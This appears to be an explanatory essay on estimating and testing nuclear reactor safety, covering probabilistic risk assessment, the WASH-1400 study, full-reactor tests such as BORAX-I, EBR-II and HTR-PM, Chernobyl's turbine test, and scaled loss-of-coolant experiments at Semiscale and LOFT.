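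Expert judgement can fill some gaps in the data, but experts tend to stick to their first answer, understate their uncertainty and move towards what they think the group believes. Analysts therefore need to question them carefully and check how much the result depends on their answers. The National Academies also warn against enlarging a sample of real tests with simulated runs. Even a million simulated runs would only establish more precisely what the model predicts, without testing whether the real vehicle behaves that way.

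### The Reactor Safety Study

Reactor engineers have applied these methods to whole power stations. At first they relied on little more than opinion. According to the American Nuclear Society, a 1957 poll of experts put the chance of a particularly severe accident at about one in a million per reactor-year. The US Atomic Energy Commission admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact figure.

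In 1972 the commission started a much more detailed calculation, led by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It took 60 people three years and cost about four million dollars. The commission's successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), published the result as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975).

Rasmussen's team used event trees to list the possible accidents and fault trees to work out how often each safety system would fail. They estimated that a core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years. American plants of the type they studied had run for only about 200 reactor-years, with no melts. By the zero-failure bound, this showed only that melts happened less than once in 67 reactor-years, so the estimate depended almost entirely on the trees.

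Critics could correct specific parts of the trees, which they could not do with a poll. About 90 organisations and individuals sent some 1,800 pages of comments on a draft. According to the NRC's *Analysis of Comments on the Draft WASH-1400 Report* (1975), one comment led the team to triple the estimated probability that certain reactors would fail to stop the chain reaction in an accident. This and other corrections barely changed the total.

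A candle started the fire at the Browns Ferry plant between the draft and the final version. The fire burned cables serving several safety systems, so a single cause disabled equipment meant to provide independent protection. The draft had considered large electrical fires but had given them no probability. The team added a figure for such fires to the final version and reported no significant effect on the results.

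That is some reassurance about cable fires, but not about other accidents that analysts have missed. The total includes only the sequences that analysts have identified and estimated, so every other sequence counts as zero. This is called the *completeness problem*. More tests of pumps and valves will improve the estimates in a tree, but they cannot add the sequences that analysts left out.

The study put an individual's yearly chance of dying in a reactor accident at one in five billion, and its summary put the uncertainty in the accident probabilities at a factor of five either way. In 1977 the NRC set up a review committee under the physicist Harold Lewis. By the NRC's own account, the committee praised the method but called some calculations "indefensible" and complained that the summary's "soothing tones" ignored the uncertainty. The NRC accepted these findings.

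### Calculated rates and the accident record

The world's power reactors have now run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, about a quarter of them in the United States. How this record compares with the 1975 estimate depends on what we count.

| What we count | Core melts | Reactor-years | Average interval | Melts expected at the 1975 rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water-cooled American plants | 1 | 5,000 | 5,000 years | 0.25 |
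| All plants, each major accident once | 3 | 20,000 | 6,700 years | 1 |
| All plants, each core in those accidents | 5 | 20,000 | 4,000 years | 1 |
| The same, plus four partial melts in early plants | 9 | 20,000 | 2,200 years | 1 |

The three major accidents are Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011, where three cores melted. The four partial melts happened at Fermi 1 in the United States, at Lucens in Switzerland and twice at Saint-Laurent in France.

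The American row is the fairest comparison, since Rasmussen's team studied only American water-cooled plants. It contains one melt, while the expected number at the 1975 rate is 0.25. If that rate were correct, there would still be about a 22% chance of at least one melt, so the row is weak evidence against the estimate.

If we count each major accident once, there were three core melts worldwide, where the estimate predicts one. If the estimate were right, three or more would happen about 8% of the time. Counting each melted core separately gives five, and five or more would happen only about 0.4% of the time, but this calculation assumes that the cores melted independently, and those at Fukushima did not. The record suggests that the 1975 rate was too low, perhaps several times too low, but doesn't clearly refute that rate.

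Downer and Ramana (2020), in *Empires built on sand*, draw the much stronger conclusion that catastrophic accidents have been orders of magnitude more frequent than official assessments predicted. This is true if we compare the accident record with calculated rates of one meltdown per million reactor-years or less. But manufacturers calculate such rates mainly for newer designs, and none of the reactors that melted down was of a newer design.

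Defenders of nuclear power can therefore reply that old accidents do not measure the safety of new plants. This is reasonable, because designers have learned from those accidents. At Fukushima, for example, flooding cut the electricity that the emergency cooling needed, and some newer designs can cool the reactor for days without outside power. But if we set the old accidents aside, we lose the main check on the figures for new plants. Newer designs have not run long enough to test a rate of one in a million, so we have to rely on the calculation.

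### Two disputes over the AP1000

Downer and Ramana examine one of these newer designs, the AP1000, built by the American company Westinghouse. Westinghouse calculated that the reactor's core would melt about once in 2.4 million reactor-years. In an emergency, water from a tank on the roof, which holds enough for three days, would run down the steel vessel that encloses the reactor. Air would enter through openings in the outer concrete building, rise past the hot steel and leave at the top, as in a chimney.

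Arnold Gundersen, a former nuclear industry executive, argued that the openings let in moisture that could corrode the steel vessel, and that they prevent the outer building from trapping any radioactivity that leaks out. Westinghouse replied that regular inspections would find corrosion long before it became dangerous, and the NRC agreed. Gundersen answered that parts of the AP1000 are unusually hard to inspect, and that inspectors had missed serious corrosion before. At Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania, corrosion had eaten through the containment's steel before anyone found it in 2009.

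The other dispute began inside the NRC, when John Ma, a structural engineer who had worked there since it was founded, formally objected to the outer building. Westinghouse planned to assemble it from factory-made sections of steel and concrete. The weaker type of section, which made up about 60% of the walls, failed a test of how it would bend under a sideways force. Westinghouse lacked the facilities for a second test, in which the force acts along the wall, so it used computer simulations instead.

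To justify accepting the design, the NRC said that the failed test was not intended for such a new type of wall, and that earthquakes mainly push along walls rather than across them. It added that the simulations used cautious assumptions and that the building code containing the tests was not compulsory. Ma replied that an earthquake would load a round building in both directions at once, and that a new design called for more caution. He also thought the software was unsuitable for such an irregular structure. Without the missing test, he argued, nobody knew the wall well enough to say which assumptions were cautious. The NRC replied that it had no specific evidence that the simulations were wrong, and it approved the design.

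Downer and Ramana are only partly right to conclude that procedure settled these disputes because evidence could not. The missing test could have been run on a larger rig, and they accept that some of the technical questions could be studied further. But nobody can test in advance how carefully maintenance crews will inspect a plant over several decades. As Downer and Ramana acknowledge, neither dispute shows that the AP1000 is unsafe. The disputes do show that the calculated rate depends on judgements about which informed engineers disagree.

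### How much confidence an extreme figure needs

Downer and Ramana argue that reactors are required to be so reliable that even small errors in the tests and models used to calculate their reliability matter. They argue that it makes little sense to be almost certain that a reactor will not fail but only 80% sure of the calculation, because doubt about the calculation should already be included in the doubt about the reactor.

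Suppose, for example, that there is a 1% chance that the AP1000's analysts overlooked something that would melt a core once in 10,000 reactor-years. This possibility adds one melt per million reactor-years to the expected rate, which more than triples, from 0.42 to 1.42 per million. To defend the original number, the analysts would have to be far more than 99% sure that they had missed no risk of that size.

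Downer and Ramana go further and argue that reactors are probably unreliable, because the gaps in engineers' knowledge that make reliability unknowable should also lead to flaws in the design. This does not necessarily follow, because engineers can protect against things they do not fully understand. A thicker wall or a backup that works on a different principle may prevent accidents that nobody predicted, even though nobody can calculate how many.

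Practitioners defend probabilistic risk assessment more modestly. Downer and Ramana report that, in professional discussions, the NRC's leading experts prefer to describe it as a way to compare design options and acknowledge its limits as a measure of absolute risk. The NRC says it combines the calculated probabilities with engineering judgement.

Comparisons are safer because some errors cancel out. In the small fault tree above, the power supply caused half of the failures. If the stuck valve, the power failure and the loss of both pumps were each three times as likely as estimated, the power supply would still cause half, and a second supply would still be the best improvement. Engineers can therefore use even a rough calculation to decide where to spend money.

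But regulators also use the absolute figures. Downer and Ramana point out that regulators treat the worst accidents as too improbable to plan for when they approve sites and draw up emergency plans. A reliable ranking of a plant's weaknesses would not justify this, because it doesn't show how often the whole plant will fail.

Rankings can also be wrong if the errors are larger for some options than for others. In the two-pump example, an analyst who assumed independence would rank a third pump as an excellent purchase because it appears to make the system a thousand times more reliable. Including the shared cause would show that the third pump makes almost no difference.

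## Safety tests on whole reactors

Engineers cannot stage most reactor accidents, so they calculate their risk. But they have staged a few on complete, working reactors, when the reactor was small and expendable or when they had good reason to think it would survive.

### BORAX-I, driven to destruction in 1954

Argonne National Laboratory built BORAX-I in the Idaho desert in 1953 to study reactors that boil their cooling water. The chain reaction depended on the water to slow down neutrons, so if the power surged, steam would push water out of the core and weaken the reaction.

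To test this, the engineers held the reactor at about one watt and used springs to eject a neutron-absorbing control rod from the core, which made the power surge. They made the surges more severe in small steps. Steam stopped every surge, although the most violent one bent the fuel plates. By 1954 Argonne had designed a replacement reactor, and the team proposed one last run that would melt some of the fuel.

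Walter Zinn of Argonne told the Atomic Energy Commission that, at worst, the site would be out of use for some weeks (Idaho National Laboratory, 2024). On 21 July the team waited because the wind was unsuitable. The next morning a light wind was blowing towards empty desert, and the team, in a control trailer half a mile away, ejected the rod.

*Experimental Investigation of the Self-Limitation of Power During Reactivity Transients* (Dietrich, 1955) reports that the power surge released about 135 megajoules and melted most of the core. The team had expected it to release 80 megajoules and melt about 4% of the fuel plates. Power peaked at 13 to 20 billion watts, at least four times the heat output of a large modern reactor, for a few thousandths of a second. The pressure probably passed 10,000 pounds per square inch, in a tank designed for 125. The explosion threw the one-ton control rod mechanism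 about 30 feet into the air and scattered pieces of fuel up to 300 feet away. Surveys gave no sign that much of the radioactive material had left the area, but contamination ended experiments at that spot, and Argonne put the next reactor about 200 yards away.

The prediction was poor because the team had very few data on surges in cold water. When Dietrich added the milder runs of 1954 and plotted the energy of each surge against how fast the power rose, all the surges, including the last, fell roughly on one line. The explosion did not fit a pattern like this. None of the earlier runs had exploded, so they could not show whether steam alone had burst the tank or whether molten aluminium had also reacted with the water. McCardell describes a similar jump in a later series of Idaho tests. Two runs melted small parts of an aluminium-plate core with no other unusual effects. The next run partly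 melted about 35% of the core, and sudden large pressures destroyed it.

Häfele complained that little general could be learned from such tests. That applies more to the explosion than to the surge. Dietrich expected steam to limit the power in any reactor that uses water both to cool the core and to slow neutrons, if steam weakens its chain reaction. But the violence of the explosion depended on thin aluminium fuel plates in cold water, and most power reactors use ceramic fuel in hot water under pressure. The test also covered only the sudden loss of a control rod, not a loss of cooling.

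### EBR-II, left without cooling in 1986

EBR-II was a research reactor in Idaho, cooled by liquid sodium, that produced 62.5 megawatts of heat and about 20 megawatts of electricity. On 3 April 1986 its operators switched off the main pumps while it was running at full power. They had disabled the automatic emergency shutdown, or *scram*, that would normally follow a loss of flow. In a second test that day, again from full power, they stopped the flow that carried heat from the reactor to the steam plant. Both times the reactor shut itself down without damage.

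The reactor's power fell mainly because the core and its supports expanded as they heated, which let more neutrons escape and weakened the chain reaction. In the first test, the core temperature peaked after about 90 seconds and then fell, staying well below sodium's boiling point. In the second, the sodium entering the core warmed by about 42°C, which was enough to shut down the reactor, and the temperature at the top of the core fell from the start. *Results and Implications of the EBR-II Inherent Safety Demonstration Tests* (Planchon, Golden and colleagues, 1987) reports that the measurements agreed well with the forecasts.

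The team had worked up to this over several years. They ran 19 loss-of-flow tests, starting at 17% power in May 1985, and after each one they compared the temperatures with the forecast before going further. They also heated fuel until it failed, to learn how long it could stand high temperatures. For the final tests they added several protections:

- In the loss-of-flow tests, a substitute scram would shut the reactor down if an instrumented fuel assembly got too hot.
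- A computer would drop a control rod if the pumps slowed too quickly.
- The motors that could pull control rods out had no power, because a rod withdrawn during a loss-of-flow test could have overheated the fuel.

These precautions also limit what the tests showed. The tests did not cover the withdrawal of a control rod. They also did not cover pumps stopping abruptly at high power, a case in which calculations showed that the reactor would still need a scram. The engineers had modified the pump drives so that the pumps took about 95 seconds to stop. A new plant would need pumps that slow down as gradually, which designers can provide.

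The result also depends on the fuel. EBR-II used metal fuel, which conducts heat well and so runs only a little hotter than the sodium around it. Many reactors use uranium oxide, which runs much hotter inside. When the power drops, oxide fuel cools a great deal, which strengthens the chain reaction. The sodium must then stay hotter to hold the reaction down. Planchon and colleagues cite calculations that large metal-fuelled reactors would behave like EBR-II, but nobody had tested one.

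They also found that mild tests, in which operators changed the flow by up to 30% and watched the power adjust, reliably indicated what would happen in the severe ones. The operators of a new plant could use mild tests to check that it responds the same way, without relying entirely on results from a smaller reactor. This works for effects that grow smoothly, but no mild test of BORAX-I gave warning of the explosion.

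### HTR-PM, a commercial plant without power in 2023

The HTR-PM at Shidao Bay in eastern China is a working power station. Two reactors, each designed to produce 250 megawatts of heat, drive one turbine. Their fuel is in graphite balls slightly larger than billiard balls, and helium carries the heat away.

After a chain reaction stops, radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel. This decay heat melted the cores at Three Mile Island and Fukushima. The HTR-PM produces about a thirtieth as much heat per cubic metre of core as an ordinary pressurised water reactor, according to Power Magazine's *Nuclear Milestone*. Its designers therefore expected the decay heat to escape through the reactor vessel before the fuel got close to 1,620°C, the limit they consider proven.

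Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2024) tested this on both reactors in August and September 2023. They ran each at 200 megawatts, then cut its power supply. The helium blowers and water pumps stopped, and no emergency cooling replaced them. The chain reaction shut down within minutes. Conditions in the reactors settled after about 35 hours, and the fuel had not deteriorated, Nuclear Engineering International reports.

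In *The pebble bed reactor at the Shidaowan nuclear power plant*, the German safety organisation GRS reviewed what this testing had established. The control rods had dropped into the core as they should, and the crew had kept the helium pressure under control. GRS thinks simple calculations are enough to show that the reactor would also survive a loss of helium. It is more concerned about air or water getting in, since both corrode graphite and water also strengthens the chain reaction. Designers have taken precautions against water, and a serious inflow of air would need two leaks at once. Still, GRS prefers to say that the reactor has inherently safe characteristics rather than call it "inherently safe", which suggests that every accident is covered.

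Decay heat is roughly proportional to the power before shutdown, so a reactor running at its design power of 250 megawatts would have about a quarter more heat to lose.

Japanese engineers have tested what happens if the rods fail too. According to the Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA), they stopped all the circulators at full power in the HTTR, a 30-megawatt helium-cooled reactor, and kept the control rods out. The core warmed briefly, the warming weakened the chain reaction, and the reactor settled at a safe level. The team has also run the reactor at 9 megawatts without the system that cools its vessel. The programme has been extended to March 2027, according to the NEA's *Loss of Forced Coolant (LOFC) joint project extended to 2027*. But the HTTR holds its fuel in blocks and has about an eighth of the HTR-PM's design power, so engineers need a computer model to apply its results to the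 Chinese plant.

A much larger core would not lose its heat so easily. Designers usually keep each reactor near 200 megawatts and build bigger plants from several identical ones, as Dong (2025) explains in *Featured article on Nature Communications*. The test result can then apply to a new plant because its reactors are the same size. The reactors also affect each other through the shared turbine, and the Chinese team tested this separately by changing the power, tripping the turbine and shutting down a reactor.

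### What commissioning covers

The loss-of-cooling tests took place before the HTR-PM entered commercial service. Every new nuclear plant goes through commissioning, though usually with less severe tests. Crews first check pumps, valves and instruments without a chain reaction. They then load fuel, start a very weak reaction and raise the power in steps. At set hold points, often near a quarter, a half and three-quarters of full power, they pause to compare the plant's behaviour with predictions and continue only if the results are acceptable. They also test how the plant responds to common upsets, such as a sudden turbine shutdown.

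The two reactors at Shidao Bay first sustained a chain reaction in September and November 2021, according to World Nuclear News' *China's demonstration HTR-PM reaches full power*. The plant entered commercial service more than two years later, in December 2023, after a 168-hour demonstration run, with each reactor still at 200 megawatts, according to Tsinghua University's *Chinese HTR-PM Demo begins commercial operation*.

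Commissioning is good at finding faults that appear in a new plant under ordinary conditions. It does not cover burst pipes, most combinations of failures, or the effects of age, which can reverse a test result. In the RBMK, the Soviet reactor type used at Chernobyl, graphite slowed the neutrons and the cooling water acted mainly as an absorber. Calculations in the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992) indicate that losing all the water would have weakened the chain reaction in a reactor with fresh fuel and its original absorbers. Once operators had removed those absorbers and the fuel had reached its normal mixture of ages, the same loss would have strengthened the reaction. A test on the new reactor would therefore have given a reassuring result that no longer held a few years later.

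### The turbine test at Chernobyl

Chernobyl's fourth reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, 23 days after the EBR-II tests, during a test of its emergency electricity supply. If the plant lost power, its turbine would go on spinning for a while, and the designers wanted to use that energy to keep the water pumps running. The plant should have tested this during commissioning, but the reactor entered service in December 1983 before this was done. A trial on the neighbouring unit in 1982 had failed because the turbine could not supply suitable current for long enough. Engineers tried again with improved equipment in 1984 and 1985.

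For the 1986 test, the crew planned to hold the reactor at 700 megawatts of heat. The regional grid controller asked them to delay, so the reactor ran at half power for hours longer than planned. When they lowered the power after midnight, it fell to 30 megawatts. Xenon, a fission product that absorbs neutrons, was building up in the core, and the operators could raise the power only to 200 megawatts, with almost all the control rods out. They changed the test on the spot and went ahead.

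At 1:23:04 the operators shut off steam to the turbine, and the pumps that the turbine was powering began to slow. Less water flowed through the core and more of it boiled, which strengthened the chain reaction. At 1:23:40 an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button to insert the control rods. Each rod had a length of graphite below its absorbing part, and as the rods moved in, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core and strengthened the reaction there. The power surged within seconds. The IAEA's advisers thought the rods had probably been decisive. Engineers at another Soviet plant, Ignalina, had discovered this fault in the rods in 1983, but nobody had corrected it.

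A Soviet commission, whose report the IAEA reprinted, found nothing wrong with the basic plan for the test. It blamed the planners' ignorance of how the reactor would behave under the conditions they had chosen. They had treated the test as an electrical one, and the rules did not require approval from the reactor's designers or the regulator.

The EBR-II team had also disabled safety systems, but they had put a substitute scram in place, measured the reactor's responses beforehand and written down the limits at which operators had to act. While trying to answer a question about a turbine, the Chernobyl crew took the reactor into a state that nobody had analysed. Any test on a real plant carries some of this danger, because it often requires creating unusual conditions and disabling protections that would otherwise stop the test.

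### Testing prototypes before licensing

Testing a prototype at a remote site can reduce the danger. In *Prototype Testing, Part 1*, Jack Devanney, a reactor developer who would benefit from easier testing, argues that governments should provide such sites. Developers would build a full-scale prototype there and subject it to every failure they say it can withstand, and regulators or insurers would accept the design only if it passed. Devanney complains that American developers need a licence to run prototype tests, but need those tests before a design can prudently be licensed. BORAX-I and EBR-II avoided this problem because they belonged to the government.

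His main example is the Fermi reactor, a sodium-cooled plant that a utility proposed in 1956 for a site between Detroit and Toledo. The government's safety advisers wanted a large prototype at a remote site first. The Atomic Energy Commission replied that models and tests of subsystems would be enough. Harvey Brooks, who led the advisers' review and later wrote the letter about Weinberg's essay, objected that new reactors always produce surprises, often from trivial details. He thought a prototype was mainly useful for finding these, since engineers can study expected problems piece by piece. The commission approved the plant. A blockage in the coolant later shut it down for four years, and it never reached full power.

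Devanney adds two European cases. By his account, German engineers at Würgassen opened all eight steam relief valves at once in 1972, and the steam-condensing chamber shook so violently that it badly damaged the plant. At Super-Phénix in France, start-up tests showed that analysts had greatly overestimated how strongly the control rods could slow the chain reaction. Both cases support full-scale testing, but because the faults were found in the plants themselves, they support tougher commissioning as much as separate prototypes.

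Cost is the most obvious objection. BORAX-I was cheap to destroy because Argonne had finished with it, but the HTR-PM took about eleven years to build and contains more than 2,200 sets of first-of-a-kind equipment. A company that planned to build only one such plant could hardly afford to wreck another first. The proposal suits small standard designs much better than large ones, because a company planning fifty identical small reactors could spread the cost of the test over all of them.

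Contamination would also be worse than in 1954. A reactor producing 3,000 megawatts of heat releases as much energy in a twentieth of a second as BORAX-I did in its final surge, and creates about as many fission products. After months of operation, its core would contain far more radioactive material than BORAX-I ever did. The developer's claims would imply that little of it would escape, but the site would have to be remote in case they were wrong.

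A prototype is also only one reactor. If it survives a single staged blackout, the zero-failure bound gives 95% confidence only that the design fails in less than 95% of such blackouts. Engineers can learn much more by measuring temperatures and flows and comparing them with a model, as they did at EBR-II, but they depend on the model for every accident they did not stage. Brooks's argument still holds despite this objection, because a design mistake is present in every copy and one prototype may be enough to reveal it. But the prototype would not reveal a bad weld in the twentieth plant or a valve that sticks after thirty years.

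## Reactor accident experiments at reduced scale

Engineers have simulated a break in a reactor's main coolant pipe in test facilities much smaller than a power plant, most with between 1/2,000 and 1/50 of a plant's volume. None of these facilities behaves exactly like a plant, so engineers also have to work out where the results from each one would be misleading.

### A broken coolant pipe

A pressurised water reactor keeps its cooling water liquid at about 300°C by holding it at roughly 150 times atmospheric pressure. Pumps drive the water through pipes called cold legs into the reactor vessel. There it flows down the *downcomer*, a ring-shaped gap just inside the vessel wall, and then up through the core. Pipes called hot legs then carry it to the steam generators.

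In a *loss-of-coolant accident*, one of these pipes breaks. Reeder and Berta, in *The Loss-of-Fluid Test (LOFT) Facility*, describe the worst case as a complete break in a cold leg between the pump and the vessel, with water pouring out of both ends. The accident then has three stages:

- *Blowdown.* The pressure falls within seconds until the remaining water starts to boil. Flow through the core slows, stops or reverses. The chain reaction dies out, but the fuel is much hotter inside than at its surface, and this heat spreads outwards. Steam covers the fuel rods and carries heat away poorly, so the *cladding*, the metal tube around the fuel, gets hotter.
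- *Refill.* Once the pressure is low enough, tanks of water under gas pressure empty into the cold legs, and pumps add more. The water falls through the downcomer and fills the bottom of the vessel.
- *Reflood.* The water rises into the core and wets the rods again, which quickly cools the cladding to the boiling point. Engineers call this a *quench*.

All this can take little more than a minute. American rules limit the calculated cladding temperature to 1,204°C, because hotter cladding reacts quickly with steam and becomes brittle.

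In a separate-effects test of the reflood, engineers might let water rise through a bundle of full-length, electrically heated rods and measure how fast each rod cools. The results of such tests often apply directly to a plant, according to *The OECD/NEA/CSNI SOAR on Scaling* (Bestion, D'Auria and colleagues, 2016), a review by reactor specialists from several countries.

The speed at which water reaches the fuel rods depends on the pressure, the pumps, the break and the steam made in the core, all of which affect each other. To include these interactions, engineers run through the whole accident in an integral test. The temperatures measured in the test do not carry over directly to a plant, because the test facility is too small. Engineers use integral tests mainly to learn the order of events and to check the computer models that predict how the full plant would behave.

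### How to shrink a reactor

The obvious way to scale down a reactor, dividing every length by the same number, changes how fast events happen. Bestion and colleagues show this with a leaking water tank. If a model tank is a quarter of the original in every dimension, its water is a quarter as deep and leaves the hole at half the speed. The hole has a sixteenth of the area, so the flow is 1/32 of the original. The tank holds 1/64 of the water, so it empties in half the time.

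A designer can restore the original draining time by making the hole half the size it would be in a true scale copy, but the water still comes out at half the speed. Matching both the time and the speed would require stronger gravity. In a reactor accident, water falls, boils and heats up at the same time, so if the model distorts the timing of one process, that process falls out of step with the others.

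Most integral facilities therefore use *power-to-volume scaling*. The designer keeps the full height and divides the flow area, the coolant volume and the power by the same number. Each litre of water then receives as much heat and falls as far as it would in the plant. In principle, the pressure, speeds and timing are the same as in the plant.

LOFT, a reactor in Idaho built to study loss-of-coolant accidents, produced 50 megawatts of heat. An OECD NEA database entry gives its volume as 1/60 of a plant's. Its power was scaled down by about the same factor, since a large power reactor produces about 3,000 megawatts of heat.

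LOFT was only about half as tall as a commercial plant. Its core was 1.7 metres tall rather than 3.7 metres, so the weight of water available to push coolant into the core was also about half. The ratio of LOFT's volume to a commercial plant's depends on the comparison. Bestion and colleagues list it as 1/50, while the coolant volumes of LOFT and the Trojan plant in Oregon give about 1/45.

LOFT used one working loop of pipes to represent three of the four loops in a plant. A second loop, with dummy equipment in place of a pump and a steam generator, represented the fourth, broken loop. Two valves at its ends opened in about a fiftieth of a second to simulate the break.

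### What narrow pipes do

A full-height facility with 1/48 of a plant's volume must have 1/48 of the flow area. Its pipes are therefore narrower by the square root of 48, or about 7. A pipe of diameter D and length L has a surface of πDL and a volume of πD²L/4, so its surface per unit of coolant is

πDL ÷ (πD²L/4) = 4/D.

Pipes that are 7 times narrower have 7 times as much surface for each litre of water. If the volume is reduced to 1/712 by making the pipes narrower but not shorter, the factor is the square root of 712, or about 27.

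This extra surface lets more heat escape. Suppose a plant lost 1% of its core's decay heat through its walls. With the same loss per square metre, the 1/48 facility would lose about 7% and the 1/712 facility about 27%. Heat loss that hardly matters in the plant would therefore help cool the smaller facility and make its emergency cooling look more effective than it was.

Hot metal can bias the result the other way. When the pressure falls, the water boils at a lower temperature and becomes cooler than the walls, whose stored heat then makes extra steam. PIPER-ONE was a model of a boiling water reactor with 1/2,200 of the plant's volume. Excluding the fuel, it had nearly two cubic metres of metal and other structure for each cubic metre of coolant, about 13 times the plant's ratio.

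Designers can partly offset the walls' effect on the experiment by raising the heating power to replace the heat lost through them, cooling the metal from outside, or enlarging the valves that let steam out. Each correction suits some stages of the accident better than others, because walls that heat the water early on may take heat from it later.

### Choosing which effects to preserve

Engineers describe a plant's behaviour with *similarity ratios*, each of which compares two effects. For example, one compares buoyancy with the momentum of the flow, and another compares the heat passing through a wall with the heat the water carries away. If every ratio were the same in the facility as in the plant, the two would behave alike.

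A reduced-scale facility cannot reproduce every effect in the reactor accurately. If the designer keeps the reactor's full height but reduces its volume, the pipes become narrow and friction increases. Wider pipes reduce the friction but hold too much water, and shorter pipes reduce it but change the layout. The main effects also change during the accident, so a facility that is accurate for the blowdown may be poor for the reflood. Bestion and colleagues call some *scale distortion* inevitable.

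Designers therefore decide which effects matter most. Specialists divide the accident into stages and choose the result they care about, such as the highest cladding temperature. They list everything that could affect it and rank these effects in a *phenomena identification and ranking table*. The facility then has to reproduce the highest-ranked effects but may distort the lowest-ranked ones.

Calculations can support the ranking. One method multiplies the rate at which a process changes the coolant by the time the coolant spends in that part of the plant. Call the result Π. The distortion is

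D = (Π in the plant − Π in the facility) ÷ Π in the plant.

Suppose water spends 20 seconds in a pipe, and heat loss changes its energy by 0.01% per second. Then Π, the product of the two, is 0.002. If the facility has 7 times the heat loss, Π rises to 0.014 and the distortion is 600%, but the water loses only 1.4% of its energy. Boiling that changes the energy by 5% per second over the same 20 seconds gives a Π of 1. If Π is only 0.7 in the facility, the distortion is 30%, but it is far more likely to change the outcome than the heat-loss distortion.

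Specialists can rank only effects they have thought of. Experiments showed that when water circulates without pumps, it runs backwards through some of a steam generator's more than 4,000 tubes, which differ in height. Bestion and colleagues estimate that a test facility needs close to ten tubes in each steam generator to reproduce this, but designers who didn't know about the effect might assume that a few could represent them all. Häfele's complaint that engineers need a preconceived idea of how the parts interact also applies here, because the ranking is such an idea and the facility's design follows from it.

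### The Semiscale tests and the hearings

In 1970 and 1971, engineers in Idaho tested emergency cooling in Semiscale, a small facility with an electrically heated core. They injected water during the blowdown, and almost all of it escaped through the break without reaching the core. As the pressure fell, water at the bottom of the vessel turned to steam, which rushed up the downcomer and swept the emergency water towards the broken pipe.

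The result alarmed people because utilities were already building large reactors that relied on this kind of cooling. The US Atomic Energy Commission issued interim rules in 1971 and held public hearings from January 1972 into 1973. Critics from the Union of Concerned Scientists and some of the government's own researchers questioned whether anyone could predict how well the cooling would work. The final rules limited cladding temperature to 1,204°C and required analysts to treat emergency water as lost if it entered while steam could still carry it out of the break.

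The effect seen in Semiscale was real, but the vessel's shape exaggerated it. The vessel was about 24 times as long as it was wide, compared with about 3 times in a plant. This narrow vessel had far more hot wall per litre of water, and a separate pipe outside it replaced the ring-shaped downcomer. In tests later in the 1970s, steam from the hot walls delayed the emergency water by 10 seconds in Semiscale but by only 0.5 to 1 second in LOFT, whose vessel was about 4.5 times as long as it was wide.

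Nobody could have reliably calculated the size of this error in 1971, so the commission reasonably assumed that the water was lost, though later tests showed that this assumption was pessimistic.

### What LOFT found

LOFT's operators started with tests in which the core produced no power. They ran the first large-break test with nuclear heat on 9 December 1978. Modro, Aksan and colleagues (1989), in *Review of LOFT Large Break Experiments*, analyse this test and the five nuclear large-break tests that followed. Four of the six show how much depended on the pumps:

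| Test | Power | Pumps after the break | Early quench from below | Highest measured cladding temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2-2, December 1978 | 25 MW | Kept running | Yes | 516°C |
| L2-3, May 1979 | 36 MW | Kept running | Yes | 641°C |
| L2-5, June 1982 | 36 MW | Stopped quickly | No | 804°C |
| LP-LB-1, February 1984 | 49 MW | Stopped quickly | No | 988°C |

Little of the emergency water bypassed the core. The best evidence came from a test in December 1984 that went wrong when the protection system took over and injected water directly into the downcomer and the bottom of the vessel, instead of into a cold leg. The bottom of the vessel filled about 31 seconds after the break, the same time as in two tests with cold-leg injection. If much water had been escaping from the cold legs, direct injection should have filled the bottom sooner.

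The first nuclear test also surprised engineers. The whole core began to cool after about 5.5 seconds and quenched, well before any emergency water arrived. They had expected the cladding to heat up quickly and stay hot until that water refilled the core.

Modro and colleagues trace the quenching of the fuel to a small imbalance between the flows into and out of the vessel. After about 3.4 seconds, the water reaching the break was hot enough to boil as it left, which reduced the outflow. The pumps were still pushing cooler water into the vessel through the working loop, so more water entered than left. The excess rose through the core and quenched the fuel.

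Later tests supported the explanation. In L2-5 the operators disconnected the pumps from their flywheels, the heavy wheels that normally keep them turning for a while. The pumps slowed almost at once, only about 9 kilograms of extra water entered the vessel, and there was no early quench. In another test the pumps slowed more gradually, about 135 kilograms entered, and the lower two-thirds of the core quenched.

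The computer programs of the time had not predicted the quench. They overestimated the flow out of the break by as much as 120 kilograms per second and calculated that water would stand still at the top of the core. Engineers applied what they had learned to their prediction of L2-3, but the program missed the quench again. For L2-5, the predicted peak temperature was within 5°C of the measured one. This close match on the most important number partly hid errors in the calculation, which put the peak much too early and missed a separate quench that moved down from the top of the core.

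Semiscale had not revealed the early quench either. Its results and the computer programs had both supported the standard picture of a core that stays hot until reflood, and both were wrong. Semiscale missed the quench partly because its solid heaters conducted heat to the surface so well that water had to remove much of their internal heat before it could quench them. A nuclear fuel rod has a small gap between the fuel and the cladding, and the fuel conducts heat poorly, so water can quench the cladding before much heat arrives from inside. According to Modro and colleagues, a nuclear rod can cool four to five times faster than one of these heaters.

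### Whether the thermometers caused the quench

Some engineers doubted LOFT's temperature readings. Technicians had welded 186 thermometers to the outside of 76 fuel rods. Each one stuck out slightly and could act as a cooling fin, so perhaps only the thermometer or a small patch of cladding around it had cooled.

An early bench test seemed to support this suspicion. A solid electric heater with thermometers on its surface quenched in about half the time of one without them. But solid heaters are poor copies of nuclear fuel. When researchers repeated the test with a heater that had a gap under its cladding, it quenched at the same rate with or without the thermometers. Similarly, in tests with nuclear fuel in another Idaho reactor, rods with and without surface thermometers both quenched.

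The most direct check came from LOFT itself, where engineers placed thermometers in the centres of three fuel rods, two of which had none on the surface. The centre of a rod cools soon after its cladding does, and all three centres cooled in essentially the same way, so the quench was real.

However, the surface thermometers made the peak temperatures look too low. In the other Idaho reactor, they reduced the peak by 101 to 115°C, mainly because they delayed steam from covering the rod and then drew heat away from it. Adding 115°C to LOFT's highest reading gives about 1,100°C, still below the limit of 1,204°C.

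How far this reassures us about a full-size plant depends on which quantities we compare. In the hottest LOFT test, the most powerful part of the core produced 52 kilowatts per metre of fuel rod, about a third more than the 39 in normal operation at Zion, a large plant in Illinois. But LOFT also had more coolant relative to its power, producing about 6.5 megawatts per cubic metre of coolant, against about 10 at Zion. The early quench also depends on the plant's layout. Modro and colleagues consider it highly likely in reactors with four cold legs, uncertain with three, and unlikely with two.

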